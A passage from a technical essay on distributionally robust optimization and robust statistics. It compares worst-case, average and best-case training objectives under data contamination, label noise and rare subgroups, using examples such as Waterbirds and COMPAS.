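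They consider an adversary who can move a fraction $\alpha$ of the clean distribution's probability anywhere before the trainer draws a sample. Their ambiguity set contains every clean distribution that could plausibly have led to the data:

$$\mathcal S=\{P:\ \mathrm{KL}(P_n,Q)\le r\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\alpha\ \text{ for some } Q\}.$$

Here $Q$ is a possible contaminated distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence allows for sampling error. The total variation (TV) distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another, allows for the contamination.

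If $P$ may be any distribution at all, this set includes a mixture of the observed data, with weight $1-\alpha$, and a single arbitrary point, with weight $\alpha$. The worst-case loss is therefore at least

$$(1-\alpha)R(h;P_n)+\alpha\sup_{x,y}\ell(h(x),y).$$

If the loss is unbounded, this is infinite for every model, however small $\alpha$ is, as it was for the five records when a fifth of the probability could be placed on any number.

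The same thing happens without contamination ($\alpha=0$), since the set still allows a weight of $1-e^{-r}$ on any point, or about 1% for $r=0.01$. Unlike the balls that only reweight the records, this set contains distributions that can include unobserved values, because Chan and colleagues measure the divergence from the data to the candidate distribution.

A bounded loss keeps the objective finite, but the underlying problem remains. The objective becomes a weighted average of the losses on the records plus some weight on the largest possible loss, and the weights tend to emphasise records with high losses. Robust statisticians do the reverse with suspected errors. The terminology is also confusing, since Kuhn and colleagues trace the term "distributional robustness" to Huber's 1981 work, where it meant protection against outliers.

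Li and colleagues find a similar problem in an earlier method meant to handle outliers, which enlarges a Wasserstein ball so that a fraction of the data can be arbitrary. As the original ball's radius shrinks to zero, the method should become ordinary outlier-robust learning, but it becomes a variant of CVaR, which is sensitive to outliers. They conclude the method is better suited to outliers in the test data than in the training data. This is good evidence for the timing rule, at least when the set has no further restrictions.

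### Restricting the clean distribution

Chan and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of restrictions on the clean distribution rather than to pessimism itself. If the clean distribution could be anything, a value of 10 among many zeros is as likely to be real as any other record, and there is no basis for ignoring it. But if the clean distribution belongs to a known family that rarely produces such values, the trainer can rule out the distributions that cause the problem.

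For example, suppose the clean data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, and at most 20% of the data are contaminated. In a very large sample, 80% of the records form a normal curve around 0 and the other 20% are exactly 10. A mean fits these assumptions only if the normal curve around it shares at least 80% of its probability with the data. The single point 10 has zero probability under any normal curve, so the other 80% of the data must lie entirely under the curve, which happens only if the mean is 0.

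The ambiguity set therefore contains only one distribution, so the pessimist, the neutral trainer and the optimist all estimate 0. ERM would estimate 2. If the trainer allows for 25% contamination, the mean could be anywhere between about −0.35 and 0.35, and the pessimist still chooses 0.

Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, had already made this point without assuming a normal or other parametric distribution. They note that unrestricted DRO pushes outlying points further out, which magnifies their influence. They therefore require the clean distribution to be resilient, meaning that deleting a small fraction of it must not change the answer much. For a mean, deleting any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution must move the mean by at most some $\rho$.

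Suppose the adversary has changed 5% of the data, and the trainer picks the resilient distribution closest to the corrupted data. The true distribution is resilient and within 5% of the corrupted data, so the trainer's choice is also within 5%, and the two distributions are within 10% of each other. Deleting at most 10% of each can therefore leave the same remainder. By resilience, the mean of that remainder is within $\rho$ of both distributions' means, so the trainer's estimate of the mean is within $2\rho$ of the true mean.

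Deleting the top tenth of a normal distribution moves its mean by 0.195 standard deviations, the most that deleting any tenth can move it. If the resilience condition uses this value, the error is at most 0.39 standard deviations, however extreme the false records are. But if insurance claims cost nothing 98% of the time and 100 otherwise, deleting the 2% of large claims moves the mean from 2 to 0. This makes the bound useless, which is unavoidable because the same data could come from customers who never claim, plus 2% recording errors.

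Zhu and colleagues show that their procedure also approximately minimises the worst-case loss over resilient distributions near the data. With unlimited data, restricted DRO is the minimax optimal method in their framework. A worst-case objective can therefore resist outliers, provided that the adversary is limited to distributions that look like clean data.

### The smallest possible confidence set

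Chan and colleagues also ask how large an ambiguity set must be. They require the chance that it misses the true distribution to fall faster than roughly $e^{-rn}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, for every distribution in the family and every contamination up to $\alpha$. They prove that if a method meets this requirement and its set varies continuously with the data, the set must contain $\mathcal S$, restricted to the family, for every possible dataset. The trainer therefore can't get the same guarantee from a smaller set, although with continuous data $\mathcal S$ must be enlarged slightly to meet the requirement.

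They then connect this set to Huber's classical estimator for the centre of a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. The estimator caps the influence of each record. In the normal case, it finds the $\theta$ at which the differences $x_i-\theta$, each limited to between $-k$ and $k$, add up to zero. For the records 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 with $k=1$, the estimate is 0.25. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would leave the estimate at 0.25 but raise the mean from 2 to 200.

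Chan and colleagues prove that, among fixed-width intervals that meet the same guarantee, one around a Huber estimator can be as narrow as any. In the worst case, it is also no wider than the pessimist's set. Pessimism about the clean distribution thus leads to an estimator that limits the influence of outliers, without a best-case objective.

For other datasets, the pessimist's set can be smaller than the Huber interval. In one normal example with 10% contamination and $r=0.4$, the Huber interval needs a radius of 1.8, while the radius of the pessimist's set eventually falls to at most 1.48. With $r=0.9$, no fixed interval is wide enough, but the pessimist's set eventually has a radius of at most 2.27.

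These results resolve the apparent conflict between DRO and robust statistics in theory, but have little practical use in training. The restricted set is generally intractable to compute, and can consist of two separate intervals when two explanations fit the data. The link to Huber's estimator applies to estimating a single unknown parameter of a distribution whose shape is known. Chan and colleagues explicitly leave open whether such an assumption is justified in practice. Nobody can write down a comparable family of distributions for photographs or conversations.

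Contamination also limits accuracy even when the assumptions hold. With 10% contamination, no amount of data can guarantee an error below about a quarter of a standard deviation when estimating the mean of a normal distribution. If the required $r$ is too high, the adversary can prevent any method from meeting the guarantee with a bounded set.

### What optimism needs

The complaint that optimists argue only by analogy is fair for sets that Jiang and Xie designed to reproduce known estimators. However, Blanchet and colleagues do give a direct guarantee for one optimistic method, based on a theorem by Zhu and colleagues. The task is to estimate the mean of a $d$-dimensional distribution whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The trainer minimises the best-case squared loss over resilient distributions near the data. With high probability,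 the error is then at most a constant times

$$\sigma\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}+\sqrt{\frac dn}\right),$$

plus a small term that depends on the confidence level. No method can improve on how this bound depends on $\varepsilon$, $d$ and $n$. The first part comes from the contamination and doesn't shrink with more data.

This optimistic method has an optimal guarantee, so "antithetical" is too strong. But the guarantee depends on resilience, the same kind of restriction that makes pessimistic methods work, and the trainer must know roughly how much of the data is contaminated. The method of Li and colleagues, which treats contamination and shift together, also assumes that the inputs in the clean data have bounded covariance.

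The timing rule is therefore a much stronger guide when the shift comes after training than when the mismatch is already in the data. If a shift hasn't happened yet, the training data contain no errors from it, so an optimistic trainer has nothing to correct and can only discard good examples. If the mismatch is already in the data, correction may be possible, but only under an assumption that separates errors from genuine records. Without one, optimistic training removes whatever the model fits worst. When the assumption is strong enough, as in the normal example, the choice of stance may hardly matter.

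### When the timing is unclear

Sampling error doesn't fit the rule well. Blanchet and colleagues place overfitting after training because it shows up on new data. But the trainer drew the unrepresentative sample before training, so by the logic of the two games, the trainer moves last and could be optimistic. The better reason for caution is that the trainer usually can't tell from a random sample which way it is off, and so can't correct for it.

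Labels that follow an outdated rule are harder to classify. Suppose moderators used to remove a certain type of post, and a new policy allows it. The old labels were right when the moderators made them. If we treat labels under the new policy as clean, the old labels are contamination from before training. If we treat the old labels as clean, the policy change is a distribution shift. The timing rule therefore leads to opposite stances on the same facts.

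Neither stance works well here. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 such posts, 800 with the old label "remove" and 200 with the new label "allow". With cross-entropy, ERM gives "remove" a probability of 80%. An optimist who discards the fifth of the examples with the highest loss deletes all the up-to-date labels and predicts "remove" with certainty. A pessimist who guards against either policy gives each label 50%. The correct answer is "allow", which the trainer can reach by using the labels' dates, rather than their losses, to find the old labels and drop or replace them.

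A model can also cause the mismatch in its own future training data. A lender, for example, learns whether accepted applicants repay but not whether rejected ones would have. Decisions made after one round of training therefore leave labels missing before the next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the ordinary loss where labels are available and a worst-case loss where they aren't, based on partial knowledge of what the missing labels could be. With repeated retraining, the model stays within a bounded distance of the stable model that training with all the labels would give.

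A worst-case objective makes sense here even though the mismatch arose before training. The best-case label for a rejected applicant is the one to which the model already assigns the highest probability, so a lender using the best-case loss would treat its own predictions as evidence and might never discover that it was rejecting good customers. The worst-case loss avoids this, but it also needs outside information to limit what the missing labels could be. Tighter limits give a tighter guarantee, and without any limits the lender would have to plan for every rejected applicant having whichever label gives the model the highest loss.

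## Is a high-loss example mislabelled or rare?

A dataset may contain wrong labels, and the model trained on it may later face a distribution shift, so a trainer can have good reasons for both optimism and pessimism. But DRO gives more weight to the same high-loss examples that trimming discards. As with the 10 among the five records, the loss alone doesn't show whether such an example is mislabelled or is a correct example from a small group.

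Waterbirds shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, count 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land in its training set. Suppose we flip 10% of the labels at random, and a model relies entirely on the background. It then has a high loss on every image whose label doesn't match the background:

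| Background and recorded label | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Land, "waterbird" | 50 | 350 |
| Water, "landbird" | 166 | 106 |

About two thirds of these 672 images are mislabelled, and the rest are the correctly labelled images of the two minority groups, all of which are included. Trimming the 672 images, as a best-case objective does, therefore removes every correct example of those groups, while upweighting them, as a worst-case objective does, means training mostly on errors. Another 24 mislabelled images have a low loss because they come from the minority groups and their flipped labels match the background.

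### The COMPAS experiments

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied this conflict on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. They trained a small network on 5,049 cases with ERM and two forms of DRO, CVaR and one based on another divergence. Both DRO methods had lower test accuracy than ERM, and it jumped up and down during training. Their training and test losses fell steadily, so the problem wasn't a failure to minimise the objective.

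Zhai and colleagues then trained a model with ERM and removed the 200 cases with the highest loss. They did this five times, starting with a new model each time, and removed 1,000 cases in total. Both DRO methods were accurate and stable on the remaining 4,049. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in this reduced dataset, both methods became inaccurate and unstable again, while ERM changed only slightly.

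The flipped labels are good evidence that errors can destabilise DRO, because we know those labels are wrong. The removals are much weaker evidence that the original data contained many errors. ERM classifies only about 69% of the test cases correctly, so many defendants probably do the opposite of what the model predicts even if every label is right. Dropping the worst-fitting fifth of the data removes such people along with any errors, which makes the task easier for DRO whether or not their labels are wrong. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove good cases and miss bad ones.

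Their estimate of the noise in CelebA has the same weakness. They used a method that discards the examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest, and found that worst-group accuracy was highest when it discarded 0.5% of them. They conjecture that this is close to the true noise level. But the smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data, so the discarded 0.5% could in principle include more than half of that group.

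### Why rare examples are worth fitting

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives the strongest theoretical reason not to discard them. He measures how far a training algorithm memorises the label of example $i$ by comparing models trained with and without it:

$$\Pr_{h\text{ trained on }S}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\text{ trained on }S\setminus i}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

If the difference is large, say above 0.5, the model gets the label right only because it saw that label.

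Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photos of one bird species from a certain angle. Many are so rare that they appear only once among the $n$ training examples. If a subpopulation's true frequency is around $1/n$, fitting its one example is likely to improve predictions for all its later members. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, fitting the example has almost no benefit. A trainer can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so getting the benefit requires fitting both kinds.

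The expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus $\tau_1$ times the expected number of these lone examples that the model gets wrong, where

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

$\tau_1$ is the expected frequency $\alpha$ of a subpopulation, given that it appears exactly once. Feldman considers a case with $n = 50{,}000$ examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a model that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%.

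A label that may be wrong can still be worth fitting. If the recorded label of a lone example is more likely to be right than any other label by a margin $\kappa$, not fitting it adds $\kappa$ times as much error as it would with clean labels. With two equally likely classes and 10% random errors, $\kappa$ is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so discarding lone examples still adds substantial error. At 40% noise, $\kappa$ is only 0.2. But when a mislabelled example belongs to a common subpopulation, the model can learn the right label from the other examples, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

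The result depends on the rest of the data giving little information about a lone example's label, and good pretrained features may make this less true. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, cautions that theoretical results on the need for memorisation may not carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

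### What trimming does to minorities

Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) measured the harm on COMPAS in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*. They divided the cases into four sets by outcome and gender, and the smallest set had the highest loss throughout training. They then flipped 10% of the labels, choosing the flips that would reduce accuracy most, and compared ordinary logistic regression with Shen and Sanghavi's trimming method.

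Trimming raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6% but also raised the disparity between men and women from 0.123 to 0.145. The disparity is the largest gap between one gender's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, among people with the same true outcome. The increase in disparity is about the size of the variation between runs, though Roh and colleagues report that it also occurred at other noise rates.

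Trimming doesn't always harm minorities. It lowered the disparity from 0.557 to 0.424 on synthetic data with 10% of labels flipped, and from 0.668 to 0.573 on COMPAS when the flips targeted one gender. If label errors cause much of the unfairness, removing them can help the affected group even if trimming also removes some of the group's correct examples.

Roh and colleagues propose limiting each group's share of the selected examples and reweighting groups that fall short. Their method reduced the disparity on COMPAS to 0.044, with an accuracy of 52.1%. But the trainer needs to know each example's group, and within a group the method still treats the examples with the highest losses as mislabelled.

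### What upweighting does with wrong labels

Pessimistic methods have been much less reliable than trimming when labels are wrong. *Just Train Twice* trains one model, gives extra weight to the examples it misclassifies, and trains a second. AFR, another method that needs no group labels for the training set, retrains only the last layer of a network, with more weight on high-loss examples. Jo and colleagues compared several such methods on Waterbirds after flipping some of the training labels at random. (The figures for *Just Train Twice* and END come from an earlier paper.)

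| Method | What gets more weight | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Groups with a high loss | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| *Just Train Twice* | Misclassified images | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| AFR | Images with a high loss | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| END | Images with uncertain predictions | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| KNN-RAD | Misclassified images, after label correction | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
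| POTER | Images similar to a clean reference set | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. An accuracy of 2.7% is far worse than guessing, and the image counts suggest a possible reason. At 20% noise, about 2,798 landbirds on land have the right label and 700 have the wrong one. If the first model relies on the background, its prediction disagrees with the label on exactly those 700. Giving them more than four times the usual weight makes the wrong labels outweigh the right ones, so the second model learns to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

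Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, found the same collapse in two methods that retrain the last layer on misclassified examples. At 30% noise, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.2% to 19.5% with RAD and from 92.8% to 0.7% with SELF, which keeps only the misclassified examples with the highest losses. They point out that giving the first model a noise-robust loss doesn't solve the problem, because its predictions still differ from the wrong labels, so the second stage still selects the mislabelled examples.

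The damage from label noise depends on the dataset. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, 30% noise lowered AFR's worst-group accuracy only from 66.2% to 63.3%, while Group DRO's fell from 69.0% to 50.1%. Jo and colleagues explain that validation on clean data resulted in nearly equal weights for AFR, which removed most of its pessimism.

### Do group labels solve the problem?

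A trainer who knows the groups doesn't have to use high losses to identify them. In Stromberg and colleagues' experiments, equal group weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on clean labels and 84.8% with 30% label noise. But the conditions were favourable, because the background labels were clean, the features came from a model trained on clean labels, and the retraining images came from the validation set, where bird type and background are uncorrelated.

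Group DRO did much worse in Jo and colleagues' tests even though it had group labels, possibly because the groups in Waterbirds combine the bird's label with the background. If the trainer forms the groups from recorded labels at 30% noise, the "waterbird on land" group contains about 39 waterbirds and 1,049 landbirds. To minimize the worst-case loss, the model then has to do equally well on landbirds labelled "landbird" and landbirds labelled "waterbird", so the best it can do is predict about 50% for each. Group DRO's 52.2% accuracy is close to what this would give.

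Group labels are also hard to repair automatically. Replacing each example's class label with the most common label among its neighbours works when a network's features separate the classes well. Stromberg and colleagues argue that this can't be expected to work for group labels, because networks trained to predict the class don't cluster examples as tightly by background or gender as they do by class.

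### Signals from the training data

Some methods track how predictions change during training instead of using a single loss. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) finds that, throughout training, a network's predictions usually match the labels of easy, correctly labelled examples and mostly disagree with the labels of mislabelled ones. For hard but correctly labelled examples, the predictions tend to alternate between matching the label and not matching it. The entropy of the predictions alone isn't enough. In one comparison, it could not reliably distinguish a harmless mole mislabelled as melanoma from a correctly labelled mole that was hard to classify.

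Persistent disagreement between a network's predictions and an example's label is a better signal than a high loss at one moment, but it probably fails for the examples in Feldman's argument. If a network can't predict a lone example's label from the rest of the data, its predictions will also disagree with that label until it memorises the example. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, describes the same problem with self-influence, the effect of a training example on the prediction for that example. Self-influence is high for both mislabelled examples and useful rare ones. Only the useful ones also improve the prediction for at least one test example, but the trainer can only see this if the test data include something similar.

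Confident learning compares each label with the predictions of models that didn't train on that example. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that confident learning flagged 4.6% of the examples in clean CIFAR-100 data, while the paper's own method flagged 1.0%. False alarms at the higher rate matter when errors are rare. If 5% of labels are wrong and a detector finds all of them but also flags 4.6% of the correct labels, nearly half of its flags are mistaken. On two sets of food photographs, 46% to 80% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong.

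Frequent, systematic errors cause the opposite problem, because mislabelled examples can then have low loss. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of 400,000 labelled documents for which nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. The resulting errors are consistent, so a model learns them as if they were correct and becomes confident in the wrong labels. Methods based on confident learning, training margins or losses can't reliably find such errors, and the audit used human review instead.

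Automatically removing examples that look mislabelled may not help, even when three detectors agree. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested this on 870,514 apps. Before cleaning, the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks the apps, was 0.793. Removing the 7,598 apps that all three detectors flagged lowered it by 0.0003, and removing the 264,694 apps that one of them flagged lowered it by 0.0232. The test labels contained errors, which could hide some of the benefit of cleaning, but these results give no reason to delete suspicious cases automatically.

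### Neighbours and repeated labels

KNN-RAD replaces each label with the majority label among similar examples, then looks for misclassified examples. In Stromberg and colleagues' tests, its worst-group accuracy was still 86.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise. In Jo and colleagues' tests, where the noise also affected the network that produced the features, it was only 68.9%.

It also fails when the errors are concentrated in minority groups. When Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the two minority groups of Waterbirds, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy was 88.1% with 10% of those labels flipped, 52.9% with 40% and 7.5% with 60%. At 40%, only about 2% of all training labels were wrong, so KNN-RAD can fail even when the overall noise rate is low.

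A detector that compares an example with its neighbours can also flag a correct label. *LEMoN* (2024), which uses neighbours to find mismatched images and captions, warns that such detectors may flag rare concepts, dialects and images from minority groups. It recommends sending flagged examples to experts instead of deleting them.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) explains why label noise is hard to correct for rare inputs. It extends Feldman's model to an input that appears several times, each time with an independent label that may be wrong. Correcting the loss for noise pushes a flexible network towards the majority label for each input. In a two-class problem where 30% of labels are wrong at random, the majority label is wrong for 30% of inputs that appear once, 16% of those that appear five times, and under 2% of those that appear 25 times. Noise correction therefore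 works best for common inputs and can make predictions worse for rare ones.

Relabelling a rare example gives it the extra evidence that common examples already have. In the Waterbirds example with 10% noise, only 50 of the 400 images with land backgrounds labelled "waterbird" were labelled correctly. A second annotator who makes independent errors on 10% of images would confirm about 45 of the right labels and 35 of the wrong ones, so a confirmed label would still be right only 56% of the time. If a third such annotator also agrees, this rises to 92%. Relabelling only the 672 high-loss images would take far less work than relabelling all 4,795, though it would miss the 24 errors with a low loss. Relabelling also wouldn't help if the annotators share a misunderstanding, as with the document categories in RVL-CDIP.

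### A small clean set

Clean examples are the most promising signal for telling mislabelled examples from rare ones because they don't depend on what the model finds hard. Roh and colleagues tested one method on COMPAS that uses a separate validation set. Its accuracy was 62.0% when that set was clean, but fell to 50.2%, about the same as ordinary logistic regression, when the set was as noisy as the training data.

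Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, compares training images with clean reference images that have the same label. It uses optimal transport to match the training data to the reference data in the feature space of a pretrained network, then gives more weight to images in regions that hold a larger share of the reference set than of the training set. Even if both images have the same loss, a waterbird on land gets a high weight because it resembles clean waterbirds on land, while a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird gets a low weight because it doesn't. When Jo and colleagues flipped 60% of the minority labels in Waterbirds, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 78.3%.

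This success partly reflects an unusually good reference set. The Waterbirds validation set has 599 minority images, more than twice the 240 in the training set. Someone with that many clean minority examples could simply add them to the training set. But POTER also worked with far fewer reference images. Without added label noise, its worst-group accuracy was 90.9% with all 599 and 89.8% with about 60, although it still used the full validation set to choose its settings. When 30% of the reference labels were wrong, its worst-group accuracy was 82.5%.

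*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a small set with reliable group labels to weight other held-out examples. Corrupting up to 40% of the labels on those other examples lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly. The paper concludes that trainers with a limited annotation budget should spend more of it on the quality of the small set, which seems right. But the small set must also cover the groups that matter, and Jo and colleagues leave open how to protect a group missing from it.

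## Does the objective change what a large network learns?

The choice of objective can affect what a network learns. In the previous tests, giving extra weight to mislabelled images made some networks misclassify nearly every bird in a group. But under some conditions, worst-case, average and best-case training produce almost the same classifier.

### When the worst case ranks classifiers like the average

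Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a result of this kind for the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is then the error rate. Their theorem covers divergence balls, but CVaR allows a shorter derivation. Suppose a classifier gets a share $e$ of the $n$ training examples wrong. The CVaR adversary can put a weight of $1/(\alpha n)$ on each of these $en$ errors, up to a total of 1, so

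$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\Big(\frac{e}{\alpha},\,1\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, error rates of 4% and 6% become worst-case errors of 40% and 60%. The order is the same, so minimising the worst-case error selects the same classifier as ERM. At error rates of 10% or more, the worst-case error is always 100%, so a classifier that is wrong 12% of the time scores the same as one that is wrong 30% of the time.

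Divergence balls behave the same way. All errors have the same loss, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate, not on which examples are misclassified. With a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5, ordinary error rates of 10% and 20% give worst-case rates of about 50% and 66%.

The best-case objective doesn't change the order of the classifiers either, except for ties. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples can be discarded, a classifier with error rate $e$ above $\varepsilon$ has a remaining error of $(e-\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, which rises with $e$. Classifiers with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ all tie at zero.

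In practice, people usually train with smoother losses such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a completely flexible model, DRO with the usual classification losses still has a solution that predicts the most likely class under the training distribution. In the earlier example, where every label is 1 with probability 0.9, using CVaR over the worst half of the data with squared loss lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.8, so the model is less confident but still predicts class 1.

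With limited data and models, DRO does change the classifier. Hu and colleagues show that, for two classes, any stationary point of the DRO objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but doesn't prepare it for any particular shift.

Some neutral methods also don't change the predicted classes. In least-squares classification with labels of −1 and 1, Hanselle and colleagues show that label smoothing just multiplies every coefficient by the same positive number, so the sign of each prediction stays the same.

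### Groups restore the difference

These results depend on the adversary being able to weight every example separately. An adversary who can only change the proportions of groups has to upweight a group's correctly classified examples along with its misclassified ones. Suppose two classifiers each have an overall error rate of 10% on data split into two equally large groups. One makes its errors evenly across the groups, while the other makes them all in one group, where its error rate is 20%. The two classifiers are equally good under ERM, but the first is better under Group DRO.

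Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models, using either classes or their subcategories as groups. The table shows the ordinary test error and the error under the worst allowed change in group proportions.

| Data and groups | Ordinary error: ERM | DRO | DRO with groups | Worst-case error: ERM | DRO | DRO with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, classes | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
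| Letters, classes | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satellite images, classes | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| Newsgroup posts, subcategories | 19.0% | 20.6% | 23.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 31.1% |

In all 12 comparisons, DRO without groups had a higher ordinary error than ERM, and it had a lower worst-case error in only two. DRO with groups had a lower worst-case error than ERM in 11 of the 12, but the test favoured it because the researchers used the same groups and radius for training and evaluation.

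### ERM on a different mixture

Group DRO can be equivalent to ERM on a reweighted dataset. Słowik and Bottou showed earlier that a local minimum of the worst-group loss is a stationary point of some weighted average of the group losses. In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (2022), they also prove a converse. Any local minimum of a weighted average is a local minimum of a worst-group objective if the trainer first subtracts a suitable constant from each group's loss.

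For example, on the five records 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, ERM's estimate of 2 has a loss of 4 on each zero and 64 on the 10. If we subtract these constants, the worst-group objective becomes the larger of $\theta^2-4$ and $(10-\theta)^2-64$. Both are zero at $\theta=2$, and moving in either direction increases one of them, so the DRO estimate is now 2 as well. With convex losses, choosing the constants is therefore equivalent to choosing the mixture.

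Without convexity, the equivalence can fail. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two group losses, essentially $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$. The larger loss is minimised at $w=0$, but the average has a local maximum there, so minimising the average moves $w$ away from the DRO solution. This can't happen if both losses curve upwards at that point. Słowik and Bottou suspect that very large networks usually avoid the problem, but say this needs more evidence.

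*MixMax* (2024) uses the equivalence as a training method. It finds the best mixture for cross-entropy or squared loss by maximising a concave function of the group weights, then fits an ordinary model to that mixture. This extends Group DRO to methods such as boosted decision trees, where it improved on balancing the groups.

DRO still differs from ERM on the original data, but the mixture of groups matters only if the model must trade one group's loss against another's.

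### Networks that fit every example

A large network may not face a tradeoff between average and worst-case loss. If it can bring every training loss to zero, then $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$ is zero for all weights $q$, and the same models minimise the average and the worst case. The training process then determines which of these models the network learns.

Zhai and colleagues show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* why weighting the examples differently may not change which model training finds. In a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples, each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. Weights change the multiples, but the result is always the starting parameters plus a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example, so every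 weighting that brings all the losses to zero leads to the same model. ERM, equal class weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters in a test on six images of handwritten digits, five of which were zeros.

They extend this to wide, fully connected networks under these assumptions:

- The weights may change during training but must settle at positive values.
- The learning rate is small, and training continues indefinitely.
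- The network is so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model around its starting point.

The difference between the reweighted network's output and ERM's then shrinks with the width $d$ at least as fast as $d^{-1/4}$, so making the network 16 times as wide halves the bound. The third assumption is the most doubtful, because networks that satisfy it hardly change their features during training, unlike ordinary networks.

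With cross-entropy, the losses never quite reach zero, but a similar result holds for linear classifiers. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* by treating whole-number weights as copies of examples. If the classes are linearly separable, gradient descent approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Copying an example doesn't change its position, so the weights don't change which boundary gradient descent approaches.

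We can also see this from the loss. Cross-entropy falls roughly like $e^{-m}$, where the margin $m$ is the right class's score minus the highest other score. A weight of 100 turns this into $100e^{-m}\approx e^{-(m-4.6)}$, which is equivalent to reducing the margin by 4.6. On separable data margins keep growing during training, so a reduction that is large when they are around 5 becomes negligible when they reach 500.

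Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in ordinary networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to the share of images classified as dogs. The effect also faded when 5% of the labels were wrong. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% for runs that differed only in their random seed. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the weights, because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine seeds. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reached similar conclusions.

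The same happened when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. But with the more extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. People typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so training may well end while the weights still affect the predictions.

### Regularisation and early stopping

The worst-group test accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues report for different training settings show how much Group DRO depends on regularisation.

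| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on parameters | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty on parameters | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

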